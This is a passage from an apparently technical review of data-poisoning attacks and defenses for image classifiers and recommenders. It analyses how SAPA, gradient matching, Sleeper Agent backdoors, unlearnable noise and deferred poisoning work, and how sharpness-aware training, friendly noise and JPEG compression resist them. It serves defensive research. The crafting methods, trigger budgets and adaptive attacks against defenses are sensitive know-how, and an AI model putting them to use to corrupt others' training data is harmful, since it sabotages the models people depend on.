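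If victims differed from the surrogate by random shifts, SAPA's tiny neighborhood could prepare the poison for much more distant models. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient, so moving along it changes the attack loss Q very little. For a model with d weights, a random shift of length r typically changes Q by about r‖∇Q‖/√d. With about 11 million weights, a random shift of length 33 would change Q by only 0.01‖∇Q‖, while SAPA's uphill step of 0.05 raises it by 0.05‖∇Q‖. These estimates treat Q as linear, and curvature might matter over a distance as large as 33.

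But the differences between trained networks aren't random. When Kiss and colleagues matched up the hidden units of two trained networks and moved one a tenth of the way towards the other, accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. They then reversed the sign of the difference in about half the weights, chosen at random. The new endpoint was just as far from the first network in every weight, yet moving towards it lowered accuracy by 0.08 points. The effects are small, and the networks were 16 times the normal width, but the results show that the size of the difference in each weight doesn't determine how a model behaves.

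### Different weights, same function

Some of the distance between two runs' weights may have no effect on their outputs. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output 2·max(0, x) − max(0, 3x). Its incoming weights are (1, 3) and its outgoing weights are (2, −1). Swapping the hidden units changes these to (3, 1) and (−1, 2). The output stays the same for every input, but the weights have moved a distance of √26 ≈ 5.1.

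The hidden units in a 512-unit layer can be ordered in more than 10^1,166 ways. If a victim were a reordered copy of the surrogate, the poison would work equally well on both, even though the victim could be far outside SAPA's ball.

Rescaling two successive layers, which changes the sharpness but not the outputs, has a similar effect. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that any positive scaling factor leaves the outputs unchanged in networks with this kind of hidden unit. According to *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020), such rescaling can also change the length of a nonzero gradient arbitrarily. A fixed radius can therefore allow very different changes in two networks that compute the same function.

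Suppose a model's output is w₁w₂ and the attack loss rises with the output. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1. Changing the weights within a radius of 0.05 can raise the output to 1.07 for the first pair and 1.50 for the second, so the second model looks much more fragile.

*ASAM* (2021), an adaptive version of SAM, avoids this by using the scale-adjusted definition of sharpness. Its uphill step is:

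v = ρw²∇L/‖w∇L‖

The multiplications and the square apply to each weight separately. With the attack loss in place of L, this step raises the output to 1.07 from either pair of weights. As *SAMSON* (2022) explains, the neighborhood becomes an ellipsoid that extends farther along larger weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. He et al. use the ordinary ball and leave other definitions of sharpness to future work.

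The scale matters even within a single layer if the network normalizes that layer's output to a standard spread, as a ResNet-18 does. Multiplying the layer's weights w by α then leaves the function essentially unchanged, so Q(αw) = Q(w). Differentiating once and then again gives:

∇Q(αw) = ∇Q(w)/α and H(αw) = H(w)/α²

Doubling the weights halves the gradient and divides the curvature by four. A radius of 0.05 then allows half the relative change it did before. Weight decay affects the size of the weights, so it also affects how much relative change a given radius allows. Adaptive neighborhoods correct for scale but still don't include reordered copies of the surrogate.

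### What remains after alignment

To remove differences in order, researchers rearrange one network's hidden units so that its weights are as close as possible to another's. They then test whether the two networks lie in the same low-loss region by measuring the loss barrier between them. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, define it as:

B(θₐ, θ_b) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of [L(λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b) − λL(θₐ) − (1 − λ)L(θ_b)]

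The barrier between two networks is the most that the loss rises above a straight line between its two end values as the weights move directly from one network to the other. Reordering the hidden units can be enough to create a barrier. In the example with two hidden units, both versions of the network output −1 for x = 1, but the network halfway between them has incoming weights (2, 2) and outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5), so it outputs 2.

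Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, in wide enough networks, reordering can almost eliminate the barrier between separately trained models. Ito and colleagues report that earlier work had to widen a ResNet-20 by a factor of 32, and a VGG-16 by a factor of four, before alignment reduced the barrier sufficiently on CIFAR-10. Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remained between aligned ResNet-20s at normal and double width. The ResNet-18 in the poisoning experiments starts with four times as many channels as a standard ResNet-20 and has a different layout, so these results don't show how well separate ResNet-18 runs would align.

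Aligning networks in pairs also doesn't guarantee that a whole group will share a low-loss region. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes an experiment with three separately trained networks, A, B and C. When A and B were each reordered to match C, the barrier between A and B was much higher than when they were aligned directly to each other, although it shrank as the networks became wider. An attacker who could align every victim to one surrogate might therefore still face victims in different regions.

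For some linear networks, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering can connect any two minima by a path along which the loss stays at its minimum. But the path may be long and curved, so a small ball around one minimum may not contain the other.

Very wide networks may not need alignment. Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of separately trained ResNet-20s at 32 times the normal width. Without alignment, the averaged network's accuracy was 2.7 percentage points below that of the original networks, compared with 5.1 points below with alignment. The loss barrier was also small, but only after they rescaled the averaged network's outputs to correct its confidence. They found that weakening weight decay could destroy this low-loss connection between the networks.

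They explain the result by showing that the averaged network behaves much like an ensemble, which combines the predictions of both networks. So the two networks can disagree on individual images even when the barrier between them is low. If a poison works on one network and fails on the other, the attacker can't predict from a low barrier whether it will work on the victim.

These studies measure loss or accuracy over whole datasets, whereas a targeted attack may involve only a single photograph. The attack loss on that photograph could rise steeply along a path where the training loss hardly changes. Measuring the barrier in Q between a surrogate and its victims would be more informative for poisoning.

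### Gains outside the neighborhood

A ball of any radius around a ResNet-18's weights contains only models with the same architecture. Recommenders are a partial exception, because Xie and colleagues can compare two models' embeddings if the tables have the same size. SharpAP's bound assumes that these embeddings are close. But LightGCN blends its embeddings before scoring, so LightGCN and WRMF can make different recommendations even if their tables are identical.

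Yet SAPA also helps when the victim has a different architecture. He and colleagues found that it raised targeted success from 73.1% to 80.1% on ResNet-18, from 68.5% to 75.2% on MobileNetV2, and from 36.2% to 41.5% on a pretrained Vision Transformer. If SAPA helped only by covering victims inside the ball, it should have had no effect on MobileNetV2 or the Vision Transformer.

Re-initializing the surrogate also improved SAPA. Its targeted success rate was 80.0% with one ResNet-18 start, 81.7% with two, 83.5% with four and 86.2% with eight, while crafting time increased from about 157 to 1,380 seconds. Covering a small ball around one surrogate evidently didn't provide all the benefit of training from other random starts, even with the same architecture.

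The best radius is another reason to doubt that coverage explains the gain. In the backdoor attack, SAPA's success rate rose from 92.7% at ρ = 0.01 to a peak of 97.6% at ρ = 0.1, then fell to 83.2% at ρ = 0.5. Even a radius of 0.5 is 66 times smaller than the estimated distance between training runs, so the attack got worse long before the ball was large enough to reach another typical run. But the uphill step also becomes less accurate over longer distances, so the decline doesn't show that covering more victims would be useless.

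### Why small shifts might still help

A weight shift may discourage poisons that depend on details of a single surrogate, leading the attacker to favor features that many trained networks share. That could explain why the benefit extends to other architectures. A plot of LightGCN's user representations by Xie and colleagues hints at this. RevAdv's fake users form tight clusters, while SharpAP's are spread among the real users. But a two-dimensional plot of one recommender can't show which features the poison uses or whether other models share them.

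Another possibility is that shifting the weights smooths a noisy gradient. Averaging gradients over many nearby models could remove quirks of a single surrogate. This explanation fits the random-noise method of Wang and colleagues better than SAPA's targeted attack, which computes one shifted gradient and keeps it fixed. A single shift averages nothing and can make the gradient more uneven by strengthening it along the directions where Q curves most.

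The shift may also change how much each prediction contributes to the attack gradient. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for one image is:

∇Q = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇zₖ

Here zₖ is the network's score for class k, pₖ is the probability it assigns to that class, and yₖ is 1 for the attacker's label and 0 for every other class. Shifting the weights changes both the probabilities and the gradients of the scores.

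Suppose that in a two-class backdoor attack, the surrogate gives the attacker's label a probability of 90% on one patched image. The factor multiplying the score gradients is then 0.1 in size. If a shift lowers the probability to 77%, the factor grows to 0.23, which more than doubles the image's influence. The attacker therefore keeps strengthening the backdoor on an image that already fools the surrogate, which could leave a wider margin for differences in the victim. This might help even if the victim is far from the surrogate.

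All three explanations are conjectures, and they could each be partly right. Comparing SAPA only with an unshifted attack can't separate them. A more informative experiment would give every attack the same targets, training images and pixel budget, then compare SAPA with these alternatives:

| Change to the attack gradient | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Average the gradient over random weight shifts, scaled to raise Q by the same amount as SAPA's step | Smoothing |
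| Use the probabilities pₖ from the shifted model but the score gradients ∇zₖ from the original one | Different weighting of the attack loss |
| Shift the surrogate towards another trained network after aligning their hidden units | Features shared by trained networks |

Each set of poisons would have to be tested on many freshly trained victims, including some with other architectures. If changing only the probabilities worked as well as SAPA, the different weighting would be enough to explain the gain. If random averaging worked as well, the worst-case direction would be unnecessary. If shifts towards other trained networks worked better, especially on unfamiliar architectures, that would support the idea of shared features.

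Researchers could also test coverage directly by starting some victims from the surrogate's weights and varying how far training moves them. If the neighborhood explanation is right, SAPA's advantage over gradient matching should be largest for victims that stay close to those weights and shrink as the distance grows.

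## Whether poisoned data produces sharper minima

Training the victim towards flat minima, for example with SAM, can protect it from poisons only if the models that the attack fools sit in sharper minima than the models it doesn't fool. Both kinds of model have to fit the same poisoned data, because the victim has no other training data.

Suppose training on a poisoned dataset could end at either of two sets of weights. At the first, the attack succeeds, the training loss is 0.010, and the highest loss nearby is 0.040. At the second, the attack fails, the training loss is 0.012, and the highest loss nearby is 0.030. Ordinary training favors the first and SAM favors the second. But if the highest loss near the first were only 0.020, both methods would favor the first, SAM by a wider margin.

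### Mislabeled examples and the volume of minima

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured flatness as a volume, the size of the region around a trained model's weights where the training loss stays below 0.1. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space and scale it to the size of the weights in each layer.
2. Move the weights in that direction until the training loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance r.
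3. Repeat this for 500 directions.
4. For a model with n weights, average rⁿ and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

Their network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has about 235,000 weights. Volume scales with distance raised to the number of weights, so making every distance 1% longer would make the volume about 10^1,016 times larger. With an exponent this large, the longest of the 500 distances determines nearly the whole result. Volume therefore reflects the flattest direction in the sample, whereas sharpness depends on the steepest direction in the neighborhood, so a model could have a large volume and still be sharp.

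For the poisoning test, Fan and colleagues took 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained some networks on these images alone and others on the same images plus mislabeled ones, then measured every network's volume on the original images. The networks that had also learned wrong labels had much smaller volumes. Adding mislabeled data equal to about 3% of the original set noticeably reduced the volume.

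In some CIFAR-10 runs, small amounts of mislabeled data didn't shrink the volume. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the networks' low accuracy and to numerical error in the volume estimate. The main experiments used simple fully connected networks, which reach only 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with all the training data.

Mislabeled images are a useful diagnostic, but they differ from clean-label poisons. To learn that one 7 is a "2", a network has to make an exception for it among similar images that it must still classify as 7s. A small change in the weights can then easily make the network misclassify some of them. A clean-label poison has the label a person would give it, so it needs no such exception. The attacker's target isn't in the training set, so misclassifying it doesn't raise the training loss.

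The volumes also describe the loss on the original images alone, whereas a victim would train on the original and mislabeled images together. Suppose a network trained without the mislabeled images gives each wrong label a probability of 1%, which is a loss of 4.6 per image. If the mislabeled images amount to 3% of the original set, they add about 0.13 to the average loss. That alone exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so this network has zero volume on the mixed data, however flat the loss around it was on the original images. A victim that trains until it fits every label can't arrive at this network.

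Correctly labeled data also shrinks the volume. Fan and colleagues measured the loss on 60 MNIST images for networks trained on only those images and for networks trained on all 60,000. The networks trained on the full set had smaller volumes but much higher test accuracy (97.7% vs. 67.5%). Mislabeled data reduced the volume more than the same amount of correctly labeled data did, but a developer couldn't recognize poisoning from a small volume alone. SAM found minima with larger volumes than ordinary training did, which is the hoped-for direction, but this doesn't show whether it leads a victim model away from a clean-label poison.

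### Unlearnable examples can flatten the loss

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, measured sharpness on the data that each model was actually trained on. Their measure, sharpness-aware learnability, shifts one layer's weights θₗ and leaves the other layers alone:

SAL(θₗ) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ 0.05 of |L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ)|

At a minimum of the loss, this measure is the usual sharpness restricted to one layer. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the change in loss, the measure can also be high during training when a small shift would lower the loss. Ye and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the layer has little left to learn from the data.

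In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, most types of unlearnable noise produced lower values than clean data, and the values fell further as training continued. The exception was error-maximizing noise, which raises a model's loss.

This flatness is easy to explain if the noise reveals the label. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct label's score minus the other label's score. A weight shift that reduces m from 2 to 1 raises the loss by 0.186, while one that reduces m from 8 to 7 raises it by only 0.0006. A model that uses the noise to predict every label can have such large values of m that small weight shifts hardly affect its loss.

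The size of the weights probably doesn't explain the difference. Ye and colleagues found that training on clean data leads to larger weights, so a shift of 0.05 is smaller relative to the weights in those models. This would tend to make the clean models look flatter, but Ye and colleagues measured the opposite.

The unlearnable distance compares datasets by counting the parameters whose sharpness value exceeds a threshold derived from the clean model, averaging that count over training, and dividing it by the clean model's count. A ratio below 1 means that the poisoned model has fewer high-sharpness parameters than the clean one. The definition requires both models to have the same architecture, but for error-maximizing noise and one-pixel shortcuts, the published ratios for the three architectures other than ResNet-18 match a division by ResNet-18's clean count. The table instead divides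 by each architecture's own clean count.

| Victim | Error-minimizing noise | One-pixel shortcuts | Error-maximizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 6.04 |
| SENet-18 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.67 |
| Vision Transformer | 1.57 | 2.36 | 1.69 |

For one-pixel shortcuts, the published ratio for the Vision Transformer is 0.82, which suggests a flatter loss than with clean data, but the corrected ratio is 2.36. All three types of noise made this architecture's loss sharper.

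The dataset also matters. On 100 classes of ImageNet, five of the six types of noise gave a ResNet-18 ratios between 1.28 and 2.27, while error-minimizing noise gave 0.01. Accuracy on clean images was at most 5% for all six. Unlearnable examples can therefore ruin a model whether they make its loss flatter or sharper.

Where the noise does flatten the loss, a preference for flat minima could make the victim rely on the noise even more. But Ye and colleagues compare models trained on different datasets, whereas training a victim selects among solutions on one dataset. On that dataset, a solution based on the pictures instead of the noise might be even flatter.

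Their results for adversarial training are another reason not to equate flatness with poisoning. Adversarial training lowered the ratio for error-minimizing noise from 0.19 to 0.12, so the model looked even less able to learn. But when Wang and colleagues used adversarial training on images with this noise, the victim's accuracy on clean images recovered to 85%. The two experiments may have used different settings, but a model with a low ratio can evidently still have learned a great deal.

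### Sharp regions around poisoned images

The best-known claim that poisons are sharp is about sharpness in pixel space. Liu and colleagues found small regions of high training loss around effective poisons. They attribute these regions to gradient matching, which has to change an image's gradient a lot while changing its pixels only slightly. Only some images have a suitable region nearby, so not every altered image becomes an effective poison.

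A high training loss there also helps the attacker. An image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty has almost no gradient, so the gradients from thousands of clean images outweigh it.

A gradient over the weights can change quickly with the pixels, though, even if the loss has no curvature over the pixels. For example, a model might have one weight θ, one pixel x and the loss 100θx. Changing the pixel by 0.03 changes the gradient over the weight by 3, but the loss is linear in the pixel. The matching argument therefore doesn't guarantee the sharp regions that Liu and colleagues observed.

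The defense that Liu and colleagues built on this observation adds noise to the training images in three steps:

1. Train for five epochs with random noise on the images, so that the network learns rough class boundaries before the poison takes effect.
2. For each image, find the largest change of up to 16/255 per pixel that leaves the network's predicted probabilities almost the same. Add this "friendly" noise to the image for the rest of training.
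3. Each time the network sees the image, also add fresh random noise, such as 16/255 up or down at every pixel.

In 20 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 0% and test accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Against Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger backdoor, the defense reduced the success rate from 83.5% to 21.5%.

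The optimized noise may not be necessary. In the same paper, uniform random noise of up to 32/255 also stopped every gradient-matching attack, with 91.6% accuracy. When friendly noise was used without the random noise, 10% of attacks succeeded.

Other groups later used the defense as a baseline for their own in *HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023), *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024), and *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025). The table gives percentages without and with the defense. The accuracy figures are from the gradient-matching tests.

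| Test | Success of gradient matching | Success of Bullseye Polytope | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 75 → 0 | 100 → 35 | 93.5 → 91.5 |
| Van and colleagues | 100 → 0 | 100 → 60 | 93.7 → 89.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | 65 → 8 | 100 → 10 | 92.3 → 87.6 |
| Branch and colleagues | 44 → 0 | 46 → 8 | 94.8 → 91.2 |

The protection against gradient matching held up in all three later tests, although Van and colleagues ran only five attacks of each kind. It lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.7 percentage points, more than Liu and colleagues had found. Results for Bullseye Polytope, which attacks victim models in which only the final layer is retrained, vary too much to give a typical success rate.

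In tests by Branch and colleagues, ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, did at least as well as friendly noise. It stopped both attacks completely and reduced the success rate of Narcissus, a backdoor with a patterned trigger, to 1.8%, compared with 8.3% for friendly noise. JPEG doesn't search for sharp regions, so the simplest explanation is that these poisons depend on fine pixel patterns that many kinds of processing destroy.

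An attacker who knows about the defense can prepare for it, and averaging the crafting gradient over a random sample of noise patterns might be enough. Similarly, crafting with random crops and flips restored gradient matching's success against victims that used them. Liu and colleagues argue that preparing for the defense would take too much computation because there are so many possible noise patterns, but an attacker doesn't have to try them all.

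Hong and colleagues' test of an adaptive attack on the defense was inconclusive. They added random noise while crafting Sleeper Agent poisons, and success against the defended victims rose from 21.5% to 31.1%. They consider the difference within the margin of error, which was 8 to 9 points for each figure. But the test used only 24 poisoned datasets, too few to rule out a real gain of ten points. They leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

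This protection doesn't extend to a victim that uses SAM to seek flat minima over its weights, because SAM leaves the training images unchanged, including the attacker's pixel pattern.

### A poison that raises curvature over pixels

An attacker can also make sharpness the goal. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, a different team from SAPA's, alter training images so that the victim performs normally in validation but fails when test images contain slight disturbances. For each training image x with alteration δ, they solve:

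minimize over θ and δ: L(θ; x) + L(θ; x + δ) − K(θ; x + δ)

K measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixel values, as the sum of the squares of all its second derivatives. The algorithm alternates between training a surrogate on both versions of the images and adjusting the alterations to keep the loss low while raising K. The alterations can be as small as 3/255.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and so about 9.4 million second derivatives, which take about eight seconds to compute. He, Tian and colleagues instead measure the curvature along a single direction, which takes 0.008 seconds and weakens the attack only slightly.

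The second stage moves each image to a point where the surrogate's loss is strongly curved. A newly trained victim may not have the same curvature there, so the case for the attack depends on experiments. In the table, the smallest fooling change is the average size of the smallest disturbance that makes the model misclassify a test image, relative to the image's size. All values are percentages, and the arrows compare victims trained on clean and on altered images.

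| Dataset and victim | Accuracy | Smallest fooling change |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72 → 72 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89 → 75 | 1.19 → 0.32 |
| SVHN (house numbers), VGG16 | 95 → 88 | 5.39 → 1.10 |

On TinyImageNet, the attack left accuracy unchanged, as intended, and cut the disturbance needed to fool the victim to a third of its size. On CIFAR-10, a developer who expected 89% accuracy would notice a drop to 75%. Altering only 40% of the images kept accuracy at 87%, but the smallest change that fooled the victim then fell only to 0.73%. The fully poisoned victim was also more vulnerable to random disturbances, with 45% accuracy when Gaussian noise was added to the test images, compared with 80% for the clean model.

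SAM gave VGG16 no protection on CIFAR-10. The smallest change that fooled the model was 0.30% with SAM and 0.32% without it. He, Tian and colleagues suggest that SAM fails because it reduces curvature over the weights, while the attack raises curvature over the pixels. For example, suppose the loss near a clean image at x = 0 is (θ − 1)² + kx², where θ is a weight and x is a pixel. Raising k makes the model more sensitive to changes in the pixel but doesn't affect SAM's updates at x = 0.

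Training that directly penalizes curvature over the pixels worked much better, raising the smallest change needed to fool the victim to 1.52%, above the clean model's 1.19%. This victim's accuracy was 80%, but the same defense lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 76% to 71%. The explanation for SAM's failure is plausible but incomplete, because He, Tian and colleagues don't report the victims' sharpness over the weights. SAM has also given some protection against altered test images in other experiments, so curvature over the weights and curvature over the pixels aren't always independent.

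### Comparing victims of the same poison

A more direct test of the premise would use poisons that work on only some victims. *MetaPoison*'s attack on the bird photograph is a good candidate, since each set of poisons worked on roughly half of 300 victims trained in the same way. Researchers could measure the sharpness of all 300 and check whether the affected victims are sharper. They could do the same with gradient matching, since in about 24% of the attacks by Xu and colleagues, four to seven of the eight victims gave the wrong label.

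Every victim of a given attack would have the same training data, so the dataset couldn't explain any difference in sharpness between them. The researchers should also measure the loss on the poisoned images separately, since an average over the full training set could hide a sharp rise on 1% of it. If the fooled victims were sharper on either measure, training for flatness might protect against the attack by reducing that sharpness. If they were as flat as the victims that weren't fooled, any protection from SAM would need another explanation.

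## Victims trained with sharpness-aware minimization

We can test SAM as a defense by training victims with it and counting how often an attack still works, without knowing how sharp poisoned minima are. He and colleagues did this for all three families of attack, comparing SAM with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on ResNet-18 victims trained on CIFAR-10. The targeted attack and the hidden-trigger backdoor altered 1% of the training images by at most 16/255 per pixel, and the unlearnable noise altered all of them by at most 8/255. All values are percentages.

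| Attack | Measure | SGD victim | SAM victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Success | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Gradient matching with SAPA | Success | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor | Success | 91.8 | 79.9 |
| Sleeper Agent with SAPA | Success | 97.1 | 85.3 |
| Error-minimizing noise | Accuracy on clean images | 21.2 | 28.9 |
| Error-minimizing noise with SAPA | Accuracy on clean images | 10.9 | 11.3 |

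SAM had no visible effect on the targeted attack. It weakened the backdoor by about 12 points, whether or not the attacker used SAPA. It raised the victim's accuracy by 7.7 points against ordinary error-minimizing noise, but almost all of that gain disappeared against SAPA's version of the noise.

He and colleagues give no standard errors for this comparison, but in their main results for the same settings, the standard errors were 3.4 points for gradient matching and 2.2 for Sleeper Agent. If the errors here are similar, the drop in Sleeper Agent's success rate is almost four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the two gradient-matching success rates would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, so SAM could still have reduced the true success rate by up to eight points.

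Because the drops of 12 points were equal, SAPA's advantage in percentage points was almost the same against SGD and SAM victims, but its relative reduction in failures was smaller against SAM victims. SAPA cut the backdoor's failures from 8.2% of patched images to 2.9% against SGD victims, or by about two-thirds, and from 20.1% to 14.7% against SAM victims, or by about a quarter.

A plausible explanation for the result on unlearnable examples is that SAPA's uphill step there follows the training loss L, as a SAM victim's does, so the noise is built to withstand the victim's shifts. In the other two attacks, SAPA's step follows the attack loss Q, which has no direct connection to those shifts. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, raised accuracy on the SAPA noise to 36.7%, so the noise isn't too strong for every training method.

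Even where SAM helped, the protection was small. An accuracy of 28.9% is far below the 94.8% a victim reaches on clean data, and a backdoor that works on 80% of patched images is still dangerous. However, these are strong poisons, and SAM might make more difference against a weaker attack such as gradient matching with a budget of 8/255, which succeeded only 35.4% of the time against SGD victims. The comparison also tested only one SAM setting, so it can't show whether a larger radius would protect better.

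### SAM as a way to find poisoned images

Other experiments suggest that SAM can make a backdoor stronger, which can help a defender. Many detectors train a model on the suspect data and look for images that the model represents unusually. They miss weak backdoors, which leave little trace in the model. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train the detector's model with SAM, which makes the trace easier to see. The developer can then remove the suspicious images before training the final model.

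One measure of a backdoor's strength is how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to clean images. Detectors worked better when the two most responsive neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.71 across several attacks and poisoning rates. SAM increased the change in the neurons that already responded most to the trigger, while the change in neurons that responded little stayed small or shrank.

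The main test on CIFAR-10 covered ten backdoor attacks and five detectors. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training images, the SAM radius was 0.1, and the defender had 250 clean reference images per class. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each detector found, averaged over the ten attacks.

| Detector | Model trained with SGD | Model trained with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 13.6 | 99.1 |
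| Activation clustering | 67.8 | 97.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 58.9 | 83.1 |
| Spectre | 42.3 | 72.1 |
| SCAn | 84.2 | 87.4 |

The average gain is 34.4 points, but half of it comes from one detector, Beatrix. Without Beatrix, the average is 21.6 points. Some detectors also raised more false alarms. When activation clustering was used against BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch, the share of clean images wrongly flagged rose from 0.1% to 13.3%. That is about 6,300 clean images, more than twice the number of poisoned ones.

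The method also rescales the model's internal features, because SAM spreads out the clean images of each class and so makes the poisoned ones stand out less. For a trigger blended into the whole image, SAM accounts for most of the improvement. Beatrix found 5.0% of these poisoned images with neither change, 27.1% with rescaling alone, 79.8% with SAM alone and 99.8% with both.

Zhang and colleagues support the experiments with a proof for a network with one hidden layer. Suppose the attacker's label is 0, so that training on a poisoned image pushes the network's output down. A neuron with a negative output weight helps lower the output. They prove that if this weight is negative enough, a SAM update increases the neuron's response to the image more than an SGD update does.

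For example, a single neuron with a response of 1 and an output weight of −2 produces an output of −2, so the network gives label 1 a probability of 11.9%. The update to the neuron's response has a strength of 0.238, which is this probability times the size of the output weight. An uphill step of length 0.1 changes the response to 0.911 and the output weight to −1.955. The output is then −1.78, the probability of label 1 is 14.4%, and the update strength is 0.282. The smaller output weight weakens the update slightly, but the network's lower confidence strengthens it more, for a net increase of 18%.

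This argument can also apply to ordinary features. A neuron that detects cats' ears in correctly labeled cat pictures can meet the same condition, and SAM would then strengthen it too. The proof shows how SAM can amplify a trigger, but it doesn't explain why SAM would amplify the trigger more than ordinary features.

### Whether the training images contain the trigger

The two sets of results seem to conflict, since SAM weakened Sleeper Agent's backdoor but strengthened the ones that Zhang and colleagues studied. The explanation may be whether the victim trains on the trigger. Sleeper Agent's patch never appears in the training images, whereas all ten of the other attacks put their trigger there. Whether a person would notice the trigger may not explain the difference, because some of those ten attacks also use triggers that are hard to see. WaNet, for instance, only warps the image slightly.

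If the training images contain the trigger, a neuron that detects it lowers the training loss by helping the victim predict the attacker's label. SAM can strengthen such a neuron directly. Sleeper Agent leaves the trigger out of the training images, so the victim learns to respond to it only as a side effect of fitting other pixel changes. The attacker chooses those changes so that the training gradient on the altered images matches the attack gradient at unshifted weights. A SAM victim computes its gradients at shifted weights, where the match may be worse.

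The label-consistent attack, one of the ten, adds a trigger to images but keeps their correct labels. Activation clustering found none of these poisoned images in a model trained with SGD and all of them in a model trained with SAM.

A problem with this explanation is that SAM didn't noticeably weaken targeted gradient matching, which depends on the same kind of match between gradients. The two studies also measured different things. A stronger response inside the network doesn't have to mean a more successful attack, because a trigger might raise the score of the attacker's label by 12 instead of 8 without changing any predictions. The share of poisoned images was also 5% in one study and 1% in the other.

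A fairer comparison would hold the patch, the share of poisoned images and the SAM radius fixed, and vary only whether the patch appears in the training images. Researchers could measure the neurons' response and the attack's success in SGD and SAM victims. If SAM strengthened the backdoor only when the training images contained the patch, the trigger's presence would explain the conflict.

### Mislabeled images and early stopping

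The case for SAM as a defense rests partly on its success with label noise, where some training images have random wrong labels. Foret and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with SAM at several noise levels. The models reached 95.1% accuracy at the lowest level and 77.9% at the highest, about as good as methods designed for label noise.

In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. They compared SGD with a version of SAM that computes a separate uphill step for each image. The best test accuracy during training was 69.5% with SAM and 52.5% with SGD. Both values are lower than those of Foret and colleagues, perhaps because Baek and colleagues used no data augmentation.

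SAM's shift can change both factors in an image's gradient, the error in the prediction and the gradient of the score. In a linear model, it changes only the first. If z is the score in favor of the image's given label and C is a positive constant that grows with the radius, SAM multiplies the gradient by:

(1 + eᶻ)/(1 + eᶻ⁻ᶜ)

With C = 1, SAM multiplies the gradient of a correctly labeled image that the model already fits well (z = 3) by 2.5, but that of a mislabeled image at z = −1 by only 1.2. Models tend to fit correctly labeled images earlier, so SAM gives these images more weight for longer and delays the learning of wrong labels.

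In deep networks, SAM's success comes mainly from the second factor. When Baek and colleagues applied the shift only to that factor, accuracy was 69.2%, almost the same as with full SAM, compared with 54.1% when they applied it only to the first, barely better than with SGD. Their analysis of a two-layer linear network suggests that the second factor keeps the hidden activations and the final layer's weights small. Adding a penalty on both to SGD raised accuracy to 60.8%, about half of SAM's gain. A later paper, *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024), instead emphasizes that SAM shrinks individual components of the gradient, which slows the memorization of mislabeled images.

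Both explanations concern what happens during training rather than the flatness of the final minimum. In experiments with 60% random labels, *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) found that SAM also begins to fit the wrong labels late in training, so a developer has to stop early to get the full benefit.

He and colleagues trained their victim models for 160 epochs. If SAM only delays the learning of unusual images, the models had plenty of time to learn them, which is consistent with the unchanged success of the targeted attack. But gradient-matching poisons have correct labels, so it isn't clear that SAM delays learning them. Measuring attack success after every epoch would help settle this. If SAM does delay it, the victims should resist the attack early in training and lose that resistance later.

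This account predicts that SAM gives little protection when every training image contains noise that reveals its label. SAM may change which images the model learns first, but every image contains the same kind of shortcut, so giving some images more weight than others doesn't make the model learn from the picture instead of the noise.

### Common and rare features

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) examined which features SAM helps a model learn when an easy feature and a hard one both predict the label. One of their datasets pairs each CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit, so a model can get the label right from the digit alone. They trained models with SGD or SAM, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features to see how well these features distinguished the pictures. The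 classifier's error was 12.7% for SGD and 10.2% for SAM. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the error for the harder feature was 20.9% for SGD and 15.1% for SAM.

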